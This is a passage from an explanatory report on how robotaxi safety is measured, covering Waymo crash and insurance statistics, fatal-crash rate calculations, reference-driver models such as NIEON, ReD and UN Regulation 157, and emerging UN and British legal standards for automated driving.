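| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. This is probably because a robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front but can't do much about the driver behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91% lower than the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, based on 13 crashes.

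The best estimate is that other drivers hit Waymos from behind less often than they hit each other, although the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. A common complaint is that robotaxis brake so abruptly that people run into them, but if that were a big problem, Waymos should be hit from behind more often. Abrupt braking could still cause some of these crashes, and it could be why the reduction isn't larger.

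Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were 82% less frequent than the human benchmark, while those in which one deployed in the Waymo itself were 95% less frequent, at 0.05 per million miles. Frontal airbags usually deploy in the car that does the hitting, so the larger reduction for the Waymo's own airbags also fits a pattern in which other drivers run into Waymos.

Jang compared the mix of crash types in driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of human crashes, without using mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had a share among driverless crashes that was 0.23 to 0.46 times their share among human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The ranges reflect different rules about which minor crashes to include. This method can cover every company,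 but it can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often, because a fleet could have twice as many crashes of every type and still have the same mix. Waymo had 79% of the driverless crashes, so the results describe Waymo more than the industry.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's descriptions of 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 in which the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 12 others, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more, somebody ran into a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four.

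Those descriptions come from the company, which is a real weakness. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact suggested that the automated car hit the other party. A language model given only the operators' descriptions classified seven of them that way. It was instructed to ignore fault and go by the geometry of the contact, but its answers still drifted towards the operators' framing. A human reader might do better, but a count of crashes in which the Waymo was blameless can't be treated as exact.

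Waymo's clearest mistakes involved stopping in bad places. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an on-ramp. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. Waymo's crash comparison leaves this crash out because nothing touched the Waymo car. That rule matches how police count human-driven cars, but it excludes a kind of harm that robotaxis may cause more often than people do. Only two of the 78 crashes were of this kind, so the effect on the overall rate is small.

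### Insurance claims

Liability claims come closer to measuring fault, because people file them only when they believe Waymo owes them money. The Swiss Re study of 25.3 million miles, by Di Lillo and colleagues, compared Waymo's claims with those against human drivers from the same postal areas. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, according to Jang's paper on pricing insurance. The reductions were 88% and 92%, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 bodily injury claims over the same distance.

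The injury result is imprecise because it rests on only two claims, which are consistent with a true reduction anywhere from about 71% to 99%. An earlier study by the same group, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims, so the larger sample strengthened the finding. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the research, but claims come from people outside the company, and neither Waymo's description of a crash nor a researcher's view of its severity determines whether a claim enters the data. Claims are therefore a useful check on the other studies, even though the totals are small.

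### What outsiders can know about other companies

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. It began with a small fleet and a safety monitor in the passenger seat, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. Without the mileage, we can't tell whether this record reflects careful driving or very little driving. Understanding AI notes that Tesla redacts nearly everything important from its federal reports, including the description of what happened.

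Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some with a test driver aboard. May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several small US cities, reported two. In one, the safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. A crash like that is weak evidence of how the car would perform on its own. Neither company publishes driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from these counts.

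More is known about Cruise, because California collected its mileage. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared crash rates in San Francisco and found a higher rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's. The data covered only about three-quarters of a million driverless miles for Cruise and about a million for Waymo, and most of the crashes were probably minor. The IIHS team judged that Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 9 of its 41 more serious driverless crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, so there will be no new data on its cars.

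Chinese operators' cars have driven many miles, but their safety is the hardest to assess. Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government publishes no crash data for robotaxis, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about the cars' crashes and faults. Outsiders mostly learn of failures too public to hide. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

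Jang's crash-mix comparison offers one piece of evidence about companies other than Waymo. In their more severe rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle hit another vehicle about a seventh as often as another vehicle hit it. The interval for that ratio runs from zero to nearly a half, and the comparison doesn't measure how often these companies' cars crash. Waymo's record is a good reason to think that safe driverless cars are possible, but it isn't evidence that another company's cars are safe.

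### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. Their report, *Driving to Safety*, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 12.5 years for 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph. If deaths occurred, measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

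The 275 million comes from a simple formula. If fatal crashes happen independently at a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). A fleet can reject any rate that would have made its clean record very unlikely, say less than 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if no events occur in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3 divided by n. Setting that bound to 1.09 per 100 million miles and solving for n gives RAND's figure of 275 million miles.

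In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman applied the same reasoning to a round human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which requires 300 million miles without a fatal crash. He estimated that Waymo, then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, would need roughly 20 years. That was right for a fleet of that size, but the fleet grew quickly, and by the spring of 2026 Waymo was driving nearly 4 million miles a week. It must have passed RAND's 275 million miles early in July. At least one death occurred before then, so the rule of three no longer applies to Waymo's record as a whole.

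### Fatal crashes involving Waymos

At least two fatal crashes had involved a driverless Waymo by June 2026. The count may be higher, because Waymo publishes no separate total for deaths. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot. The impact threw him into the path of another car, and he died in hospital.

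Neither crash looks like the Waymo's fault, but a fair comparison of crash involvement has to count both, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit while stopped at a red light. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes a similar crash in Los Angeles in July 2026. By Waymo's account, a car struck a pedestrian, swerved across the road and hit a Waymo. If anyone had died, it would have counted as another fatal crash involving a Waymo.

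For a count above zero, we can use the Poisson distribution instead of the rule of three to calculate an interval. The upper end is 7.2, the expected number of crashes at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is 0.24, the expected number at which two or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 271.3 million miles gives the first row below. The other rows show how the result would change if the true count were higher.

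| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.09 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.23 to 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.40 to 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.60 to 4.3 |

The IIHS data provide a reasonable human rate to set beside these. From 2021 to 2024, people in the four urban areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about six. Two is a third of that, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The evidence leans towards Waymo being safer on deaths and falls a little short of the usual standard of proof. A third or fourth fatal crash that nobody has publicised would weaken it considerably. (The human figure also covers all types of vehicle and isn't weighted to the streets that Waymo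 uses.)

Counting only the crashes that a Waymo started gives a more favourable result. No Waymo is known to have started a fatal crash, so the rule of three applies again, and the upper bound is 3 ÷ 271.3 million, or 1.1 per 100 million miles. American drivers had 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 2024, counting each crash once. If one driver starts each fatal crash, Waymo has driven just enough miles without starting one to suggest that it starts them no more often than people do. This comparison is rough because pedestrians and cyclists start some fatal crashes and the national figure includes rural roads and freeways.

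The 95% drop in serious-injury crashes does not show that deaths have fallen by as much. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, and it contains only about three crashes. If both known fatal crashes are among them, two-thirds of Waymo's crashes in that category killed somebody, while the share for human drivers is probably closer to a tenth. One more non-fatal crash would change Waymo's share a lot, but a high share is what one would expect, because a robotaxi can avoid causing severe crashes and still be unable to stop a speeding driver from hitting it.

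### What a software update does to old evidence

All these calculations treat 271.3 million miles as the record of a single driver, but Waymo changed the software many times over those miles. Jang's insurance paper notes that a software release can change a robotaxi's risk overnight, whereas the driving of the human population changes only gradually. Some updates change almost everything. In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Miles driven on version 11 would be weak evidence about version 12's crash risk.

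Koopman's figure of 300 million miles depends on no update ever introducing a new defect, an assumption he calls wildly favourable. Without that assumption, the problem is much harder. If a new version has driven 20 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper bound from those miles alone is 15 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate. A regulator who disregarded all the older miles after each update would never learn anything useful about deaths.

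Injury crashes happen often enough to test a new version quickly. Waymo's fleet drives nearly 4 million miles a week and should have fewer than three injury crashes in that distance, while average human drivers would have about 15. If an update made the cars as dangerous as the average driver, the company would probably notice within a week or two of releasing it to the whole fleet.

Waymo pools its miles across all versions of its driving system. It argues that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that safety researchers routinely pool versions of a technology, as they did with automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total and that it tests each release separately before putting it on the road. The published figures give Waymo some support. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at both 170.7 million and 271.3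 million miles, so the most recent 100 million miles must have been about as safe as the earlier ones. But a pooled average could easily hide a bad release that ran for a few weeks.

Jang's model lets each version have its own crash rate but assumes that the rates are related, so older miles still count towards the estimate for a new version, but with less weight. That weight depends on how much versions have differed in the past. This works well for common crashes, where the differences show up in the data. There are too few deaths to measure those differences, so estimates of the death rate depend mostly on the analyst's assumptions.

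A software update that caused one extra fatal crash every 50 million miles would add 2 per 100 million miles, nearly as many as human drivers have in total. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, the first such crash would happen after about three months on average, and the company might have replaced the software by then.

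## How is an attentive or careful driver turned into a test?

A crash rate averages over millions of miles, so it can't show whether a good driver could have stopped for a child who ran out from behind a van 12 metres ahead. To judge a single event like that, researchers put a simulated driver, which engineers call a reference driver, in the same place at the same moment and calculate what would have happened.

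The two methods also detect different faults. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, point out that good overall performance can hide poor performance in one type of collision or with one type of road user. Comparing the car with a reference driver separately for each group of conflicts can reveal these weaknesses. But the comparison doesn't measure how often the car gets into conflicts, so a car that often gets into them could still do well if it reacts well to each one.

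### How Waymo's model times a reaction

NIEON, Waymo's attentive-driver model, combines a response time with an evasive manoeuvre. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* only requires an attentive driver to be looking ahead through the windscreen and not be sleepy or intoxicated, so somebody absorbed in a hands-free phone call could qualify. The model is more consistently attentive than any real driver, since everyone looks away sometimes. It doesn't respond faster than humans can, because its response times come from ordinary people who happened to be looking ahead.

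Engineers have often assumed that drivers react after a fixed time, such as 1.25 seconds after the brake lights ahead come on. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain why this works badly in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*. Across published experiments in which a car ahead braked, average response times ran from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars explained 88% of the variation. A fixed time also needs a clear starting point, and brake lights don't always provide one. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake, so its brake lights don't call for an emergency response.

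Engström and colleagues start the clock when something surprises the driver. For a car ahead that brakes, the method has four steps:

1. Write down what the driver would have expected, such as that the car ahead would keep going.
2. Mark the first visible evidence against that expectation, such as brake lights on an open road.
3. Mark the moment when the evidence becomes conclusive. The team used the point at which the other car's image on the driver's retina widens by 0.05 radians per second. A car 1.8 metres wide reaches that point about 13 metres away if the driver is closing on it at 5 metres per second.
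4. Measure the time between the two marks, called the ramp-up time, and put it into a formula:

response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the danger is obvious at once, the ramp-up time is zero and the driver starts to brake or steer after 0.63 seconds. If the danger takes two seconds to become obvious, the driver responds after 1.57 seconds.

The team fitted the formula to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes recorded by cameras in volunteers' cars. They then compared its predictions with average response times from four simulator experiments.

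| Gap to the vehicle ahead, and how hard it braked | Ramp-up time | Observed response | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s, 0.60 g | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s, 0.51 g | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 1.5 s, 0.35 g (truck drivers) | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 2.5 s, 0.55 g | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

The formula does much better than a fixed 1.25 seconds, though in the slowest case it predicts that drivers respond 0.8 seconds sooner than they did. It is less reliable for predicting how one person will respond in one crash. Ramp-up time explained only about 30% of the variation among the 36 events, so some attentive drivers would react well before the predicted time and others well after it, but NIEON uses a single predicted time for each conflict. The team also dropped five events in which the driver never responded, which may have made the predicted response times slightly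 too short.

Other conflicts need their own rules, and Waymo has built a library of them from further driving data. In head-on conflicts, for example, drivers tend to see the danger and wait before responding, according to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), so a reaction time measured behind a braking car would be misleading.

After the response time, NIEON brakes. Its deceleration reaches 8.3 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, in just under 0.3 seconds. Waymo also simulates swerving left and right while braking, and keeps the best of the three results. A person would have to choose one without knowing the outcome, so this makes the model harder to beat.

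### Sixteen conflicts in Chandler

Waymo's main published test of NIEON, from 2022, uses fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran its first driverless taxi service. An outside engineering firm reconstructed crashes from 2008 to 2017 using police reports, photographs and other records. Waymo's *Replaying real life* summarises an earlier study that simulated the company's software in 72 of these crashes. In some, the software replaced each of the two drivers in turn, so there were 91 simulations in total.

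In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had created the danger, and it avoided every crash, mostly by obeying the rules of the road. This was an easy test, since many of those drivers had been speeding or running red lights. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 20 of those crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, and in three simulations another vehicle hit it from behind. The remaining 16 required hard braking or swerving.

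Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, ran NIEON through those 16 conflicts. NIEON avoided 10 of the crashes (62.5%) and Waymo's software avoided 12 (75%). The team estimated that NIEON cut the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software by 93%.

The counts of 10 and 12 differ by only two crashes, both at intersections, so the percentages are weak evidence of how NIEON and the software would compare in conflicts generally. The individual cases are more persuasive. NIEON crashed in six, each with a vehicle turning left across its path, and the software had a lower injury risk in all six, mainly because it responded earlier. In three of them, NIEON hadn't started to brake or swerve before the impact. Waymo ran the simulations on its own simulator, but it built in pessimistic processing delays for its software.

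These results are old, and so is the software they describe. SAE International scheduled a version by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) for publication in April 2026, but it gives the same figures for the same 16 conflicts, so it isn't newer evidence.

By late 2022, Waymo had extended the method and was using NIEON as a pass mark for new software in San Francisco and Phoenix. Kusano and colleagues describe a large set of simulated emergencies, grouped by type of conflict and road user. The software must match or beat NIEON across each group, though not in every case. The groups aren't weighted by how often such emergencies happen, so the results can't be used to predict a crash rate.

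The other extension is a new model. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, short for Reference Driver, which it now uses to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. It developed the underlying method with Delft University of Technology. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe a simulated driver that repeatedly does the following:

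- It estimates where the other vehicle is from how large it looks and how fast it is growing, and misses growth too slow for a person to notice.
- It predicts many paths the other vehicle might take, and treats those that obey traffic rules as more likely until the vehicle breaks one.
- It compares the likely outcomes with what a driver wants, such as keeping up speed, staying in lane, avoiding collisions and leaving a safety margin.
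- It adds up the mismatch over time, and once the total passes a threshold it makes a new plan.

For NIEON, people followed written rules to mark when the surprise began and ended. The new method generates the timing, the choice between braking and swerving, and the manoeuvre itself. Schumann and colleagues adjusted its settings by hand to match how people responded when a car ahead braked and when an oncoming car crossed into their lane. With the same settings, the method also closely reproduced how people in a Canadian simulator responded when another car pulled out in front of them. This is better evidence that the method generalises than NIEON had, though city driving involves many more than these three kinds of conflict.

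### The driver model in the UN's motorway rule

Regulators have also used a reference driver, in the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system for motorways. The regulation took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and UNECE's *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h. It simulates a "competent and careful" driver in three kinds of emergency: a car cutting in, a car ahead moving aside to reveal something in the lane, and a car ahead braking hard. The system must avoid any collision that the simulated driver could have prevented.

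The regulation offers two models of this driver. Performance model 1 reacts and can only brake:

- **Perception:** it notices a cut-in once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, and takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
- **Delay:** another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
- **Braking:** deceleration builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². (It can reach 0.85 g once the other car is fully in front.)

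In performance model 2, the simulated driver can respond as soon as the other car moves sideways, if that movement would bring the two cars into conflict. The model then calculates whether the gap would be long enough if the other car suddenly braked hard. If it wouldn't, the simulated driver brakes, gently at first. The model uses a reaction delay of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s².

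Suppose the automated car is doing 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and a car in the next lane is doing 70 km/h (19.4 m/s). When the slower car is 18.1 metres ahead, it starts to move into the automated car's lane at 1 m/s. The gap closes at 8.3 m/s, so it is down to 15 metres by the time the slower car has drifted 0.375 metres sideways.

In model 1, that gap shrinks by another 9.6 metres during the 1.15 seconds of perception and delay, then by 4.5 metres more as the braking force builds up. Less than a metre is left, but the driver would need about 2.4 metres to lose the remaining 6.1 m/s of closing speed, so the cars collide.

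Model 2 compares the gap with the shortest one that would be safe if the other car braked at 7 m/s² and the automated car braked at 6 m/s² after its delay:

27.8 × 0.75 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 6) − 19.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 58 metres

The actual gap is far shorter, so the model calls for comfortable braking at once.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the driver starts to react | 15.0 m | 18.1 m |
| Time until braking starts | 1.15 s | 0.75 s |
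| Gap when braking starts | 5.4 m | 11.9 m |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | about 4 m/s² |
| Result | Hits the other car at a closing speed of 17 km/h | Matches its speed with about 2 m to spare |

The driver who brakes about half as hard avoids the crash, because that driver starts 0.8 seconds sooner. The same cut-in is therefore unpreventable under model 1 and preventable under model 2, and the regulation lets assessors take guidance from either. A system that hit the other car here would have an excuse under one model and none under the other. (Model 1 would need a gap of about 16.5 metres instead of 15, or slightly less with the stronger braking.)

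*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the estimated chance of a skilled, attentive driver preventing a collision depends strongly on the choice of driver model. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) adds that reducing real traffic to a few numbers, such as a constant sideways speed, can also change the result. Whoever sets the parameters therefore partly determines whether a collision counts as one a good driver could have avoided.

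Earlier braking also has drawbacks. Cars wander within their lanes, and a driver who braked at every wobble would annoy passengers and surprise the traffic behind. Model 1 therefore excludes the first 0.375 metres of sideways movement.

### Giving the car a driving test

Driving examiners assess people by watching how they approach a junction, give way and choose a speed, without simulating a reference driver. They can fail a candidate who never comes close to a crash. Transport authorities in Britain and the Netherlands are adapting this approach for automated vehicles.

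The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, describes two efforts to turn a careful driver into a test. In Britain, the agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to apply the examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. They intend to use it first when companies apply to run commercial pilots. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific standard for automated lane keeping, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This is much clearer than "a good driver", since the Netherlands already has a way of deciding who gets in. It is also presumably a higher standard than an ordinary driving licence requires.

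Under the British draft principles, a vehicle should predict hazards as well as respond to them, adapt its driving to the road and weather, behave in ways other people understand, and take particular care around those most at risk, including children. An examiner testing for this could mark a car down for its approach speed on a street with a school and a row of parked vans, even if no child appeared. None of the simulated emergencies in Chandler or in Regulation 157 could reveal that fault. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* argues that simulated testing in general has the same limitation, because it mostly concentrates on avoiding collisions and neglects the rest of driving.

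Behaviour-based tests also have weaknesses. Two examiners may disagree about whether 18 mph was too fast, and neither can arrange for a child to run into the road. A short drive is also weaker evidence about software than about a person. Someone who handles 30 junctions well has probably learned a general skill, whereas software might handle 30,000 and then fail at one with an unusual layout. The UK government expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be collectively as safe as those drivers. That is plausible, but Great Britain has no large self-driving fleet on which to check it.

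The two kinds of test are good at finding different faults, so there is a strong case for using both, and international guidance is moving that way. In May 2026 the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposed recognising both reference drivers and behaviour-based tests in the guidance for a planned UN regulation on automated driving. A later version, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers combine them, does not presume that either is better, and says each manufacturer should explain its choice. The drawback of this flexibility is that two companies could both claim to match a careful and competent driver after passing quite different tests.

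### Reacting well at the wrong speed

NIEON takes over at the moment of danger, at whatever speed the car was already going, so it tests how well the car reacted but not whether it should have been going slower. The table shows the effect when a child steps out 12 metres ahead. It uses NIEON's braking and its rear-end response time of 0.63 seconds, plus a hypothetical robotaxi that responds in 0.4 seconds.

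| Driver | Speed before the child appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 25 mph | Hits the child at 18 mph |
| Robotaxi | 25 mph | Hits the child at 11 mph |
| NIEON | 20 mph | Stops with 0.3 m to spare |
| NIEON | 15 mph | Stops with 4 m to spare |

The robotaxi beats the attentive driver at 25 mph, and an attentive driver at 20 mph wouldn't have touched the child. Both comparisons are correct. A company could quote the first after a crash, while a parent would care about the second. (This is the dispute behind a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo hit a child near a school.)

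In one simulated crash in the Chandler study, for example, NIEON had a higher risk of causing serious injury than the driver in the original fatal collision. That driver had been travelling just under the speed limit, while NIEON inherited its speed from Waymo's software, which was travelling at the limit. The difference was small, but the supposedly better driver did worse because it could not choose its own speed.

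Leaving out a car's speed matters a great deal because much of safe driving happens before an emergency. Of the 36 Chandler crashes that the responding driver could have avoided, Waymo's software avoided 20 by slowing early or otherwise driving sensibly, and another 12 by braking hard or swerving. The NIEON comparison covers only the 16 conflicts that remained after the first 20, so it leaves out a strength of Waymo's software. It would also leave out a serious weakness if a car habitually drove too fast.

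Besides speed, NIEON inherits an ordinary driver's expectations. It starts timing the response when someone departs from normal behaviour, for example when a pedestrian steps off the pavement. A careful driver passing a school at home time already half expects a child to step out, and people respond faster to things they expect. So even if the speed were right, the model could allow too much time for a response.

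### How far can anyone specify anticipation in advance?

Waymo's researchers don't dispute the limitation. Scanlon and colleagues deliberately left out the earlier driving so that any difference in the result would come only from the emergency response. If NIEON had also chosen its own speed, a worse result for the robotaxi could have meant slow reactions, a high speed or both. They suggest a second reference model for avoiding conflicts in the first place. This is a good defence of NIEON as one test among several, but it doesn't justify using a NIEON result alone to show that a car was driving carefully.

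Part of the missing test is a simple calculation. A driver with NIEON's response time and brakes can stop within 12 metres only when travelling at about 20 mph or less. An engineer could repeat this calculation for every gap between parked vehicles and compare the result with the car's actual speed.

It is hard to decide which gaps between parked cars a driver should slow down for. Someone could step out 6 metres ahead on almost any street with parked cars, and a rule that the car must always be able to stop in time would limit it to about 12 mph on all those streets. Schumann and colleagues had the same problem with their model. When it treated every physically possible movement as a threat, it was far too cautious and reacted to cars in the next lane because they could swerve. They fixed this by adding the assumption that other people usually follow the rules. A careful driver also assumes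 this, but drops the assumption sooner near a school, a ball in the road or a person looking at a phone.

A test of anticipation has to estimate how likely a hidden hazard is and how much delay is worth accepting to guard against it. This is manageable on a motorway, where there are few kinds of hazard and they involve vehicles the car can see. Performance model 2 reduces anticipating a cut-in to a few equations, but it starts from the automated car's current speed and looks only a few seconds ahead. Under this model, driving at 130 km/h in heavy traffic wouldn't count as a fault until another car began to cut in.

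City streets are much harder. Active inference, the method behind ReD, could in principle help because it favors safety margins and actions that reduce uncertainty, such as slowing down to see past an obstruction. An earlier model of this type has simulated how drivers deal with blocked views. But the published crash tests of the newer model set the driver's initial speed, so they don't show whether it would have slowed for the van. Waymo calls ReD a careful, competent benchmark "for collision avoidance", which is narrower than carefulness in the ordinary sense, because that also covers how a driver approaches a hazard.

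Engineers can also write rules for situations they know about, such as a lower speed past a school at the start and end of the day. The draft British principles go further and call for action that suits the context, without giving numbers. That wording covers situations nobody has listed, but an examiner must decide afterwards what the context required. It would be fairer to record the judgment beforehand. Assessors could watch video of a car's approach that stops before a child appears, and write down the highest speed they would accept. They wouldn't know whether a crash followed, so hindsight couldn't influence them, and the spread of their answers would show how much good drivers disagree.

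## What standard of human driving do laws require?

The UN's new rules and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act both use the careful and competent driver as their standard, although it is the hardest of the four comparators to measure. Britain also aims to improve road safety overall. The United States, where most of the evidence about driverless cars comes from, has no federal rule on how well an automated driving system must drive.

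| Source of the standard | Level of safety | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | At least that of a competent and careful driver, with no unreasonable risk | Enters into force on 30 January 2027 at the earliest |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The same | A template with no force until a country writes it into its own rules |
| Great Britain | Vehicles as safe as careful and competent drivers, and better road safety overall | Act passed in 2024; draft principles published in June 2026 |
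| European Union | No unreasonable safety risks | Existing rule for fully automated vehicles |
| Germany's ethics commission | Less harm than human driving | A guideline from 2017, not a law |
| United States | No federal standard for driving performance | Plans for rules and voluntary guidance |

### The UN's competent and careful driver

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle standards voted for two sets of rules, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington's Inside Global Tech, explains that they have much the same technical content but different legal effects. A UN Regulation binds the places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States,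 China and Canada.

The draft of Regulation 185, as quoted by the UK government, requires "as a general concept" that the system be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The system must also be free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A system could plausibly meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a car might drive as well as a careful person on ordinary days but have a fault that stops every car in the fleet at once.

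Under the rules, the manufacturer writes a safety case rather than passing fixed tests. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For a street with parked vans, a company might claim that its car protects children at least as well as a careful driver would. Its argument might be that the car slows down whenever parked vehicles hide the pavement, and its evidence might come from simulations, track tests with a dummy and drives on real streets. Officials review the case and can demand audits or more tests. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft template.

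Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The older motorway rule, Regulation 157, has equations for its simulated driver, while Regulation 185 leaves the manufacturer to propose its own way of applying the standard and persuade the authority to accept it. This makes sense for a robotaxi, which faces far more kinds of hazard than a few equations can cover, but the result will depend heavily on how well officials can examine a company's case.

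### When the UN rules take effect

Regulation 185 can enter into force no earlier than 30 January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July, and countries have six months from then to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will be adopted and enter into force the same day. Even then, it won't apply to a country that has objected or has chosen not to start applying it on that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the June vote. That month may be the time the UN expected to need to send the notice, which went out five weeks after the vote.

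Global Technical Regulation No. 26 needed only the forum's vote. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that signed the underlying agreement should then start a process to adopt some or all of it. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

Official guidance on what "competent and careful" means will probably arrive after the Regulation. The forum plans to adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The draft treats the careful driver as a general concept that applies to any technology, and it favours neither simulated drivers nor behaviour-based tests. According to UNECE's summary, it also tells manufacturers to account for national differences and to choose and interpret data on human drivers appropriately.

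Careful driving in Tokyo may not look the same as careful driving in Paris, so if countries recognise one another's approvals, one country's officials could end up accepting another's idea of a careful driver. Regulation 185 also contains requirements with no matching provision for assessing them, which British officials listed in autumn 2026. The working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. The FIA, an international motoring federation, described the rules as a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), which seems right.

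### Britain's two aims

Before Britain legislated, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, consulted on three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause a crash through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

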